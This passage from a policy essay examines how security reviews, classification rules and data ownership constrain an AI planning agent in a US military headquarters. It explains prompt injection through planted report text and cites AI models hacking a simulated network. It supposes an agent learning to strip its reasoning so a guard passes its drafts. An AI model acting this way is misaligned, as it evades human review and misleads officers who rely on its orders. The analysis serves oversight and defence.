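| A new model replaces the old one | Scans and an assessment, usually no new ATO | None directly, though old habits of checking may no longer suit it |
| The agent gets a connection to another fuel database | An agreement between the two systems, perhaps a new decision | None directly |
| The agent gets write access to the tasking system | An agreement between the two systems, perhaps a new decision | Large, if permission to save an order also allows its release |
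| Orders go out after half an hour unless someone objects | Probably none, because the software is the same | Large |
| A clerk takes over the captain's check | Probably none | Large, if the clerk does not read the drafts |

Continuous authorization makes technical updates easier still. Under U.S. Army (2024) policy, the Army's chief information officer can grant it to a system that already has an ATO. Automated tools test each software change and block it if it fails, and dashboards and alerts track the running system. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT official, told GovCIO Media & Research (*New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*) that the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. Continuous authorization suits fast-changing AI models, but in July 2025 the Pentagon was still working out what an AI system must do to qualify.

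The Pentagon launched a replacement for the framework in 2025, after months of vowing to "blow up" the old one, MeriTalk reported. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct keeps all seven steps. The Department of Defense's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, groups the first three under "design" and renames the rest "build", "test", "onboard" and "operations". The more important change is in operations, where automated dashboards show risks in real time and a watch officer can disconnect a dangerous system. If somebody hijacked the planning agent overnight, the watch officer might be the headquarters' best protection.

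The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* call for more automation of risk management, partly to reduce human error. Automated checks can cover code, network traffic and settings. If a captain stops reading an AI agent's drafts, none of these change, so the watch officer would get no alert.

### Whether anyone must read the order

NIST defines information security as protection against unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The planning agent does nothing unauthorized when it files an order under a permission it legitimately holds, even if the order is wrong and nobody has read it.

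NIST recognises a similar gap in privacy. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading personal records but does not prevent harm by people authorised to open them. Federal agencies therefore run privacy programmes alongside their security programmes, and the framework gives privacy officials their own tasks at several steps. It has no comparable official for decisions that a headquarters delegates to software.

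An authorizing official could still ask whether a draft order may go out unread. NIST counts people and processes as parts of a system, so the boundary could include the night desk and its half-hour rule. Under the Department of Defense guide, officials should consider an AI system's mission and the actions it performs. They must weigh risks to operations and individuals, and a driver on a dangerous road could easily be one of those individuals. But none of the tasks in the seven steps requires officials to ask whether a draft order may go out unread, and each organisation decides how much risk from AI it will tolerate.

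An authorizing official has good reason to require that a human read the planning agent's orders purely as a security control, and could do so without taking any view on who should command. In its defence act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days. Courtney lists the threats the policy must cover, including prompt injection, in which hostile text leads a model to follow an attacker's instructions. The planning agent reads reports from many sources, and an enemy might plant a sentence in one of them that makes the agent send every convoy down the same road. Least privilege would limit the damage, and so would an officer who read the order and questioned the routes.

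Security rules written for agents could make such a requirement routine. NIST's control overlays for AI agents adapt the standard security controls to this type of system. Because the Pentagon treats NIST's publications as authoritative for its framework, a system owner in a headquarters could apply the overlays when selecting controls. An official could also draw on the 2026 guidance on agentic AI from the National Security Agency, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies.

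The Pentagon already requires human approval in a related area, software development. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. A person must review and approve any change that AI makes to software functions critical for security or safety. Developers must treat AI-written code as "unverified input", remain accountable for it, and record which models and versions they used.

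If the planning agent rewrote the program that files its orders, somebody would probably have to approve the new code. The rule requiring that approval would not cover the orders the program then filed. It would be easy to write a similar rule for orders that treats an AI's draft as unverified until a named officer has opened it. The log would then at least show who was responsible for reading the draft.

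The same instruction could also apply to the half-hour rule in another way. Each service or agency has to determine the risks of an AI capability for its particular use before deployment, and unread convoy orders are clearly such a risk. However, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction's full text, also directs teams to examine work processes before they develop software, to get the most out of automation. Someone who studied the night desk for that purpose might well recommend the half-hour rule.

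### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version January 2023), seems a natural place to look for a rule about what machines may do without a person. It is best known for requiring that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

An order for fuel trucks does not use force, and the planning agent is not a weapon in any ordinary sense. The Department of Defense guide cites the directive for weapon systems, including autonomous vehicles. Its instructions for software on a local server or in the cloud, where the planning agent would run, do not mention the directive. However, the guide tells teams that develop AI models to write test plans that follow the directive, apparently without limiting this to weapons. Such tests might show how often the planning agent picks the wrong road, but they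 would not determine who has to read its orders.

Planning software that works closer to a weapon, as some of Agent Network does, is a harder case. If an agent matches a target with a rocket battery and files the order to fire, there is a strong argument that it has become part of a weapon system. The argument is weaker if the agent only ranks the targets and an officer chooses, although the ranking may largely determine the officer's choice.

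The directive therefore looks like a poor substitute for the question the security review leaves out. It probably protects most where an agent is close to firing a weapon, and little where the agent handles fuel, routes and readiness. Yet a mistake about a route can also kill people, and staffs are likely to hand logistics over to agents long before targeting.

### The Army's "very high risk" prototype

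An authorizing official's review forced changes to a military command system in 2025. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's project to bring planning, communications, drone control and battlefield tracking onto one platform. On 18 July, the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) named a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, for the $100 million contract. Anduril's partners included Microsoft and the data company Palantir. Anduril said its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

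On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the authorizing official for Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, signed a memo that called for treating it as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, describes the findings. Any authorized user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed to be assessed.

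Many of those 600 or more vulnerabilities may have been trivial, but the Army could not know that yet. Chiulli mainly feared that an enemy could get into the platform and stay there undetected. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, also quotes the memo's criticism of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without actual oversight.

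A planning agent on that platform would have had the same unlimited access as everyone else, so it could have used intelligence that the readers of its plans weren't cleared to see. If a convoy had gone down the wrong road, nobody could have worked out from a log which report the agent had used or who had released the order.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the team had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. This may be true, since the published counts of code flaws concern third-party applications. But the open access and the missing log were faults of NGC2 as a whole, and the absence of vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform would not fix them.

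Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) reported on 2 October that the Army had worked with the developer on the fixes. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated summary and so a weaker source, Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work.

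The Army then expanded the project. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* describes a series of exercises with two infantry divisions since September 2025 and quotes an official who sees moving too slowly as a bigger risk than moving too fast. By the end of July 2026, the Army was preparing to give parts of NGC2 to more units, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and had chosen Anduril to lead the platform's common data layer.

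By August the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). Scanning continues while the software is in use, and the Army has kept out vendors that could not meet its security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

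The review very probably improved the system. Chiulli had found unassessed applications on the platform and warned that an intruder might go unnoticed. A year later, the Army was assessing every application and had tools that could spot and isolate a suspicious one. According to the memo, people had been adding software without a proper process, and they had little obvious reason to stop until somebody objected. Anduril may still be right that some of these improvements would have happened anyway.

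There is also little sign that the memo delayed the project. On 30 September Anduril was already advertising a live-fire exercise in which soldiers used NGC2 to fire 26 howitzer missions. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tests the platform, argues that building everything and scanning it afterwards "would take forever". Chiulli's memo supports that view, because it came while the developers were still building and could fix things. A refusal at the end of a two-year project would have been far more expensive, and the Army's leaders would have been under much more pressure to overrule it.

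The case is weaker evidence that security review limits an agent's authority. The published findings cover access, logging and flawed code, but not whether soldiers acted on an AI's output without reading it. Almost all the evidence for the fixes comes from the Army and its contractors. Perhaps the memo's most alarming finding was that a soldier's clearance did not limit which data the soldier could open, and Axios does not report whether it now does. Axios also does not mention a signed ATO, so it is unclear who, if anyone, formally accepted the remaining risk.

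## What classification boundaries let an agent read and write

On the NGC2 prototype, a soldier's clearance made no difference to what they could open. Classification is meant to prevent that, for software as well as for people. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, the deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, calls adoption the toughest challenge. AI has to run "in the right enclave", meaning a separately secured part of a network, and still reach the material it needs. These aims conflict because, under the standard rules for computers that hold secrets, the more an agent reads, the fewer places it can write to.

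### Impact levels and the networks behind them

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage a leak would do. The Pentagon grades cloud services separately, by impact level (IL), which caps the sensitivity of the data a service may hold. The levels up to IL6 come from the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), published by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks.

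| Level | Data it may hold | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information with no special protection, such as published material | The cloud provider's internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government restricts | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
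| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, the secret network, unless the cloud stands alone |
| IL7 (semi-official) | Information above secret | Separate networks such as JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence |

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and dropped the first and third, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*. The largest practical step is from IL5 to IL6, where users move to a different network. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide from the security company Coalfire, counts 94 additional controls or enhancements that a provider may need for that step.

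DISA's guide does not define IL7 and leaves missions above secret to other policies. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", which DISA removed to avoid confusion and possible inaccuracy, according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Pentagon nevertheless used the term IL7 in May 2026 when it announced agreements to put commercial models on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

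An impact level limits what data a cloud service may handle, but does not entitle an agent running there to open any particular file. The planning agent's fuel figures would probably count as controlled information, because they show which brigades can move, so the agent would need at least IL4. DISA allows a programme office to process less sensitive data at a higher level, so the office could run the agent at IL6 and copy the fuel figures up to it. Moving the agent's orders back down to a lower level is much harder.

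### Compartments, need-to-know and allies

Military labels combine a grade, such as secret, with a set of categories usually called compartments, each covering something like one project or one type of source. Under the rule in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993), a reader's clearance must be at least as high as the document's grade and must include every compartment on its label. Someone with a top-secret clearance for project A can therefore read a secret paper about project A, but not a secret paper about project B.

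Four grades and eight compartments allow 1,024 labels (4 × 2⁸). In practice people use far fewer, and a military example that Sandhu cites has 21.

Compartments are a formal version of need-to-know, the principle that people should see secret material only if their work requires it. The principle is hard to apply to search agents. A logistics captain can ask the intelligence section for reports on roads and bridges in the area. A search agent is used partly to find reports that nobody thought to request, so its operators can't easily say in advance what it needs to see. The intelligence section can give the agent access to everything, which defeats the principle, or provide a narrow feed that may leave out a relevant report.

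Limits on sharing with allies work like another compartment. Some American documents are marked NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals from seeing them, while others list the countries that may see them. Nationality also limits access below secret. DISA lets foreign personnel use cloud services at IL4 and above only where Pentagon policy allows it and the authorizing official approves, and it lets only Americans administer them. An allied officer in the joint headquarters might therefore need special permission to see unclassified data on fuel stocks.

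### No reading up, no writing down

The usual rules for handling these labels inside a computer go back to *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the research organisation MITRE. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the later, definitive version of the rules in simpler notation.

Let A ≥ B mean that label A is at least as strict as label B, counting both grade and compartments. Every program has a clearance, which is the strictest label it may ever read, and a current level, at which it is working now. The clearance must be at least as strict as the current level. For an ordinary program p and a document d, the rules are:

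- p can read d only if level(p) ≥ classification(d).
- p can write to d only if classification(d) ≥ level(p).

In plain words, a program may not read up or write down. Suppose it reads one document, d₁, and writes another, d₂. The two rules together then give:

classification(d₂) ≥ level(p) ≥ classification(d₁)

A program may write only to places at least as restricted as everything it can read. Any file it can both read and change must be at exactly the program's current security level.

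The ban on reading up copies the rule for paper documents, while the ban on writing down deals with a danger peculiar to software. Bell and LaPadula worried that a malicious program with permission to read a secret file would copy its contents into a file with a lower label. People without a secret clearance could then open the copy without breaking the ban on reading up.

This ban applies only to "untrusted" programs, meaning any that nobody trusts to put information only in correctly labelled files. The term does not imply suspicion. An agent built on a language model is untrusted in this sense, because its developers cannot prove which facts from its sources will appear in its text.

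Unlike the agent, the captain on the night desk can read the bridge report, then pick up an unclassified phone and tell the drivers to take the southern road, because the army trusts a cleared officer to leave out the secret parts. The rules restrict an agent more than the officer it assists, and they often place a person between the agent and the outside world. Having a person there is probably the best argument for treating classification as a safeguard, although that person may only retype what the agent wrote.

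The rules also explain why a text drawn from several sources takes the strictest label among them. Sandhu points out that information could flow from anything a program reads to anything it writes. If a security system can't track what happens inside the program, it has to treat the output as if that information did flow. A summary of one secret and nine unclassified reports is therefore secret, even if the program used only the unclassified ones.

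When sources carry compartments, the combined text takes the highest grade and every compartment. If one source is top secret in compartment A and another is secret in compartment B, the result is top secret in both A and B. The combined label can be stricter than either source's, so fewer people can read the text. Lists of permitted countries shrink in the same way. Combining a report open to Britain and Poland with one open to Britain and Canada produces a text that only Britain may see.

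An agent's memory makes this worse. If the planning agent keeps one set of working notes for months, a single secret report makes the whole set secret, and a few compartmented reports could bar most of the headquarters staff from reading it. The operators can avoid this by starting a fresh session for each task and keeping separate notes at each classification level, but the agent will then lose some useful information.

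Bell and LaPadula's two rules protect confidentiality, but they do not protect the agent from bad information. Sandhu distinguishes confidentiality, which in a command system means keeping the enemy from learning a missile's target coordinates, from integrity, which means keeping the enemy from altering them. The rules allow an agent at the secret level to read unclassified files, so a prompt injection in a supplier's fuel report could reach the agent without breaking either rule. A later model by Kenneth Biba reverses the rules to protect integrity, but an agent that followed both models strictly could read and write only at a single level.

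### Where the resupply order can go

The planning agent now needs three sources for its resupply order, each on its own network. The report about the bridge is secret and closed to allies, which can be written as (secret, {US only}). The brigade's readiness report is secret but open to allies, or (secret, { }), where the empty brackets mean that no compartment applies. The data on fuel stocks is unclassified, or (unclassified, { }). An order based on all three is labelled (secret, {US only}).

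What the agent can do depends on where its operators run it.

| Where the agent runs | Bridge report | Readiness report | Fuel stocks | Where it may write its order without a secrecy review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret network closed to allies | Can read | Can read | Can read | That network only |
| Secret network shared with allies | Cannot read | Can read | Can read | Either secret network |
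| Unclassified network | Cannot read | Cannot read | Can read | All three networks |

The agent on the closed network can plan best, because it can read all three sources. But it cannot deliver the resulting order to an allied transport company or to the unclassified supply system that sends instructions to the depot.

An agent on the unclassified network has the opposite problem. No secrecy rule prevents it from writing directly to the supply system, but it can read only the fuel stocks and will probably choose the broken bridge. Like other limits on reading, this one makes the agent's orders worse without reducing its authority.

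The table shows what the rules permit, but secret and unclassified networks are physically separate, so somebody has to copy the fuel figures to the secret network before the agent can read them. A one-way device can do this without letting any data back out. The main concern is malicious software, since moving unclassified figures to a secret network reveals nothing to outsiders.

Running a separate agent on each network does not solve the problem. The unclassified agent could fill in the supply system's forms, but someone or something would still have to tell it to use the southern road. That instruction is based on the bridge report, so it has the same classification.

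### Who or what reviews the transfer

Sending the order to the ally or to the supply system requires a cross-domain transfer, which is an exception in the theory. Sandhu describes a case in which information may pass from a high level to a low level only through a sanitising process. The ordinary rules for labels do not determine what that process should let through, so people have to decide.

An automated filter, a person or both do the sanitising. A filter, often called a guard, can check that a message has the right format and label and contains no forbidden words. A person has to check the message when its meaning matters. In an American headquarters, a foreign disclosure officer normally decides whether material may go to a particular ally. Before text goes to the unclassified supply system, someone with authority over the information has to agree that what remains is no longer secret.

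A reviewer can see that the order "ten fuel trucks, southern road, depart 03:00" quotes nothing from the bridge report. But if the convoy changes its route within an hour of the strike, the enemy may work out how quickly American surveillance spotted the damage. The reviewer might approve the order, delay it or remove any mention of the bridge.

Removing the reason for an order makes the order harder to question. If engineers repair the bridge by midnight, an allied transport officer who knows why the convoy was sent south could suggest returning to the original route. Without the reason, the officer can only follow the order or object that the southern route is longer.

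The reviewer judges what an enemy could learn from the text. Someone else decides whether the trucks should go, and the reviewer may know nothing about fuel, so this human check covers only secrecy.

Disclosure review can still catch mistakes. Under the night desk's half-hour rule, the disclosure officer might be the only person who reads the order before it takes effect, and might notice that the convoy is heading for the wrong brigade. That benefit is accidental, so the headquarters could easily lose it. Once the staff see that orders in a fixed template nearly always pass, they have good reason to let the guard approve them automatically. This makes sense for secrecy, because a form with a unit, a route and a time reveals less than free text. An order between two American units on the same secret network never reaches a disclosure officer.

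### Over-classification and the ACME pilot

Many labels are stricter than they need to be. For example, an analyst may report that a bridge is down, which anyone in the nearest village can see. Probably only the source, such as a satellite or informant, needs to be secret, but if the analyst puts one label on the whole report, the agent must also treat the state of the bridge as secret and closed to allies. Such over-classification makes agents less informed and cross-domain transfers more frequent.

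Nobody has good figures for the extent of overclassification. Lauren Harper reports in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the last government-wide count of classification decisions covered 2017. That year officials made 58,501 original decisions, in which someone decides for the first time that information needs protection. They also made 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone reuses classified information and carries its label over.

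Derivative classification decisions outnumber original ones by more than 800 to one, so a single overcautious label can carry over into many later documents. Classifying the planning agent's orders would also be derivative, and an agent that drafts all night could add to the total much faster than a captain could. Harper wants agencies to count the derivative decisions that new technologies generate on classified networks.

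The Pentagon hopes AI can improve classification labels. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. His memo calls for a small first deployment within six months, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. Feinberg blames the existing procedures for incorrect labels that trap data and make it harder for systems to work together.

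In its August request to industry, the Air Force also tied ACME to joint command and control and complained that manual classification prevents the Pentagon from sharing data fast enough, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. Vendors had one week to reply. Since the Air Force was still looking for suitable technology a month before Feinberg's order, ACME may have been less finished than the order suggests. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a rollout meant to help with the growing volume of classified material.

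People have too much material to handle. The Air Force notice described hundreds of officials with original classification authority who use outdated programs and make frequent errors. It also described a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. A reviewer who read 300 pages every working day would get through about 75,000 a year. At that rate, the backlog would take one person nearly 1,900 years, or a staff of 190 about ten years, not counting new pages.

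Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with information that people protect too much, protect too little or mislabel. Wallin also expects it to help allies, who may receive important material late or not at all because of over-classification. Wallin thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to be a serious worry.

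Wallin worries that software could also misclassify information faster, with nobody catching the error. An enemy might then get the information from an ally with weaker security. Combining documents poses a subtler danger, because several harmless releases can together reveal a secret. One convoy order reveals little, but a month of them may show where the army is preparing to attack. Wallin also questions how short the pilot seemed.

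### What is lost if machines set the labels

Feinberg's phrase "authoritative reference" could describe a database in which officials record their decisions and software looks them up. Very little would be lost by using such a system, because much derivative marking already consists of finding the right entry in a guide, and software may well do that more consistently than a tired analyst.

Letting software make original classification decisions would be a much larger change. American rules assume that a person with special authority makes them. *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, the regulation on classified information, requires training for original classifiers and a specific justification from any agency that wants the power to classify. A named official can explain why a fact is secret and admit a mistake. Harper proposes rewarding employees who successfully challenge a label, and this would work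 best if someone could explain the label.

Harper also describes how the State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret. If agencies disagree this much, software has no consistent set of correct answers to learn from. A model trained on past decisions might reproduce the habits of the more secretive agency. It might still be an improvement if it showed where agencies disagree and sent those cases to a person.

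Everything else in Bell and LaPadula's scheme depends on the labels. McLean (1987) points out that the model does not forbid changing an object's level, and that a complete ban would be too restrictive. A computer could in principle relabel every file as unclassified, show it to everyone and still follow both rules. Anyone who uses software to lower labels must therefore trust it as much as the officers it replaces, and it would be hard to trust a language model that much.

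Errors that are too lenient are also hard to reverse. Under the federal regulation, information that someone declassifies without proper authority remains classified, and officials must restore its markings. However, an ally that has already read the information will still know it. DISA recommends encrypting data in cloud services partly because destroying the key can erase spilled data. But if the same key protects other files, they become unreadable too.

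For the planning agent, the most important safeguard to be lost could be the disclosure officer's review. The agent drafts an order, classification software labels it as open to allies, a guard checks the label and passes the message, and the tasking system delivers it, all without a person reading the order. This is another case of autonomy creep, but here three officials separately approved the agent, the classification software and the guard.

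It would still be better to fix the bad labels and separately require a qualified person to read the order. If a correct label lets the ally see that the bridge is down, its transport officer can check the order properly, which is more useful than a check by a disclosure officer who happens to read it and knows nothing about fuel. ACME's pilot could easily fix only the labels, because Feinberg's stated aims concern classification and the movement of information, not decisions in headquarters.

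### Whether a boundary can hold a capable agent

Bell and LaPadula's rules describe what a secure computer would permit. Rushby notes that they rest on an unstated assumption that the machine enforces the permissions it records. For ordinary office software, this depends mostly on whether the engineers did their work properly, but an agent with strong hacking skills could itself look for their mistakes.

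The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start.

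The test used a simulated company, not a military secret network, and did not involve a cross-domain device. A model with its safeguards on might refuse to attack, and real defenders might stop it if it tried. The head start makes the test a poorer guide to what an outside attacker could do, but this matters less for a planning agent, because the headquarters would give it an account, connections to several systems and a reason to use them.

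Physical separation still helps a great deal, because an agent on a network with no link to the outside cannot send its order there, however skilled it is. But a headquarters needs links, because the drivers are on the other side, and every link adds something that an agent might defeat. The boundary is then only as good as the device that enforces it and the people watching that device. US Strategic Command's chief information officer told the panel on which Shaffer spoke that the command is working on a registry of AI models and of who has access to them. A command without such a list would struggle to notice an agent using access it should not have.

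An agent could also weaken the boundary without breaking into anything. Suppose the guard rejects every draft that mentions the bridge and accepts drafts that give only a route and a time. If the agent can see which drafts pass, it may learn to leave out its reasons. The secret stays safe, but the captain receives short orders that contain no reasoning to question.

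## How divided data ownership limits an agent

Even within a single secret network, the planning agent may be unable to open many of the records it needs. Jananne Swoopes, the Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence, told the panel on which Shaffer spoke that the sections for operations, logistics, plans and communications need to share data much faster, GovCIO Media reported. Those sections often work in the same building for the same commander. Some records are closed because of their classification, but others are closed even to people with all the necessary clearances.

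### Why the records stay closed

Each armed service bought most of its systems separately, for its own needs and from its own budget. Systems can differ even within one service. While testing NGC2, the Army had two divisions try different designs for handling data so that it could compare them. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* reports that the 4th Infantry Division's design was new, while the 25th's grew out of a modernised older network. An agent written for one division would probably have needed extra work before it could read the other's records. In a joint headquarters, any service that updated its software could also break the planning agent's connection to that service's depots.

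Incompatible formats are a weaker barrier than they used to be. One depot might record fuel in gallons and another in truckloads, while a third emails a spreadsheet every morning. Older software needed a programmer to reconcile these, but a language model can often work out what a column means from its heading. It can also guess wrong, and if the agent misreads 40 truckloads as 40,000 gallons, the resulting order will look as well prepared as a correct one.

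A contractor may control the interface, the technical rules by which one program requests data from another. Under US procurement rules, the government usually gets weaker rights to technical data that a company developed entirely with its own money. A service may therefore have to pay the company that built its fuel database before the planning agent can read the service's own figures. In its January strategy, the Department of War told managers who buy AI to demand interfaces that other companies can use "without prime contractor support". That should help with new purchases but would do little for a fuel database that a service bought fifteen years ago.

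Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, so an agency can't open a database containing such information to a logistics agent unless those procedures allow it. Some reports are also marked ORCON ("originator controlled"), which means a recipient needs the originating agency's permission to pass their contents beyond the organisations that first received them. If the bridge report has this marking, the planning agent might be allowed to read it but not to repeat its contents in an order to a brigade outside those organisations.

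Many data owners gain nothing by sharing. A depot that opens its records has to answer questions about them, may look bad if the figures are poor, and will get some of the blame if they leak. The benefit goes to others, such as the brigade that receives its fuel on time, so a reasonable officer at the depot will put off answering a request for data.

A good resupply order draws on six kinds of record, so even a small chance of refusal by each owner can often leave the agent without some of them. If each owner agrees nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the agent gets all six only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If each agrees seven times out of ten, it gets all six about 12 percent of the time and usually gets only some of them.

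### Five years of orders to share

In May 2021, the US deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon's organisations to open their data. The memorandum, *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), set out five "data decrees". They would apply to a depot's fuel records roughly as follows.

| Data decree | Effect on the depot's fuel records |
|---|---|
| Share as widely as possible, because all data is an "enterprise resource" | The service keeps the records on behalf of the whole department |
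| List data in a shared catalogue, with specifications for the interfaces | The agent's developers can learn that the records exist and how to request them |
| Use automated interfaces that outside systems can reach and machines can read | The agent can query stock levels without waiting for a clerk to export them |
| Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software | The service can replace its contractor without losing the use of its records |
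| Follow industry's best practices for security | The depot can give the agent a read-only account and log what it opens |

The catalogue is "federated", meaning that each organisation keeps its own list and the lists are linked. The memorandum also gave the chief data officer access to all the department's data, but in disputes over sharing the officer was only to "facilitate the adjudication", without the power to decide.

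In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's chief AI office to enforce the decrees. The services and other organisations had 30 days, until 8 February, to deliver their current catalogues at every classification level. The under secretary for intelligence had the same deadline to arrange parallel access to intelligence data. Hegseth said in a January speech, quoted in GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, that the effort would include "mission systems across every service and component", so it extends well beyond office records.

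The January orders also gave the chief AI office more power over data owners. The office can direct the release of any of the department's data to "cleared users with valid purpose", within security guidelines. An owner that refuses a request from the office must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also oversees the chief AI office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

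The seven-day rule might help a logistics section with a planning agent less than the section hopes. The rule covers only requests from the chief AI office, so the section would first have to persuade that office to ask on its behalf. The rule also sets no deadline for answering a request, so a data owner could still cause a long delay by neither agreeing nor refusing.

It is also unclear whether an agent counts as a "cleared user". The natural reading is that the officer who runs the agent needs the clearance and the agent operates under it. "Valid purpose" is equally vague. Resupplying a brigade is obviously valid, but the phrase does not distinguish an agent that drafts the resupply order from one that sends it.

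There is little public evidence on compliance. There appears to be no public count of how many organisations met the February deadline, how many refusals went to Michael, or how often the chief AI office has used its power to direct a release. The Pentagon has good reason to keep the catalogues secret, but publishing these counts would reveal almost nothing to an enemy. Hegseth had to repeat an order from 2021, which suggests that many catalogues were incomplete, though his request for "current" ones implies that some existed.

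In May, Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the chief AI office, told Federal News Network that none of the Pentagon's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". Mapes said the office was still pushing basic data management. It was also rebuilding Advana, which the 2021 memorandum had made the single authoritative data platform for the Pentagon's top leaders. Advana began as a tool for the comptroller and took on so many uses that the department has since split it into three programmes and renamed it the War Data Platform.

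GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* quotes Col. Richard Becker, who runs communications and IT for the Army's Intelligence and Security Command, as saying that the department lacks "a good grasp" of "where our data is". A working catalogue would provide that information. Becker is one colonel speaking at a lunch and may not have seen the central catalogue, but if a senior technical officer in an intelligence command can't find the data, an agent's developers will probably struggle too.

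### The Army's common data layer

The Army is trying to solve part of the problem with engineering. On 22 June 2026 it announced a common data layer for NGC2, which Anduril will lead. The layer sits between soldiers' applications and the Army's data stores. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) lists its parts. Software from Anduril and Palantir forms a "data mesh", which links data in many places, from devices in the field to cloud servers. Raft supplies registries of the available data and services, tools that convert data between formats, and federation tools, which let a program query several stores without first copying them into one.

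The planning agent might search the registry for sources of fuel figures for the area and find three. The federation tools would then send its query to all three, the conversion tools would put the results into one format, and the agent would receive a single table. Without the layer, a developer would have to find each source, learn its format and build a connection to it.

The exercises that preceded the layer are the best public indication of what it could open. In May the 25th Infantry Division connected sensors, artillery systems and airspace management through one platform, with participants in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines. An agent on such a platform could check whether a planned artillery mission would cross a friendly helicopter's route, which would otherwise require access to at least two separate systems. The two divisions' designs will also converge,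 so the same agent should be able to read data from both. The Army has not published a full list of the layer's contents, and it is unclear whether they include fuel and readiness.

Army officials told Breaking Defense that they plan to equip all 11 divisions with the layer within five years, while Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators in May that it should take two or three. Even then it will be an Army system, and an Air Force depot, an ally's trucks and the national intelligence databases will stay outside it unless their owners agree to connect them. Conversion tools can turn litres into gallons, but somebody still has to find out whether two military units mean the same thing by "fuel on hand".

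Common access also removes some chances to question what an agent does. When the planning agent needs six separate agreements, six owners can ask how it uses their data, and one of them might ask who reads its orders. With a single connection to a common layer, perhaps one official asks, or nobody does. The Army could compensate by attaching conditions to that connection, such as a rule that an agent with access to fuel and transport data may only save drafts.

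Becker would go much further and, as banks do, put all data on one network and place controls on the data itself instead of separating networks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a bank owns its records and can order its departments to share them, while a joint headquarters depends on services, agencies and allies that it does not command. Pooling data is also only as safe as the controls on each record, and the Army's 2025 prototype gave every user access to all the data.

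### What an agent does with part of the picture

The argument for silos as a safeguard is that an agent without data can't do much, which is sometimes true. If no depot will share its fuel figures, the planning agent can't plan resupply, and the logistics section may use it to summarise meetings while a captain writes the orders. Everybody then knows that the refusal has confined the agent to a narrow task.

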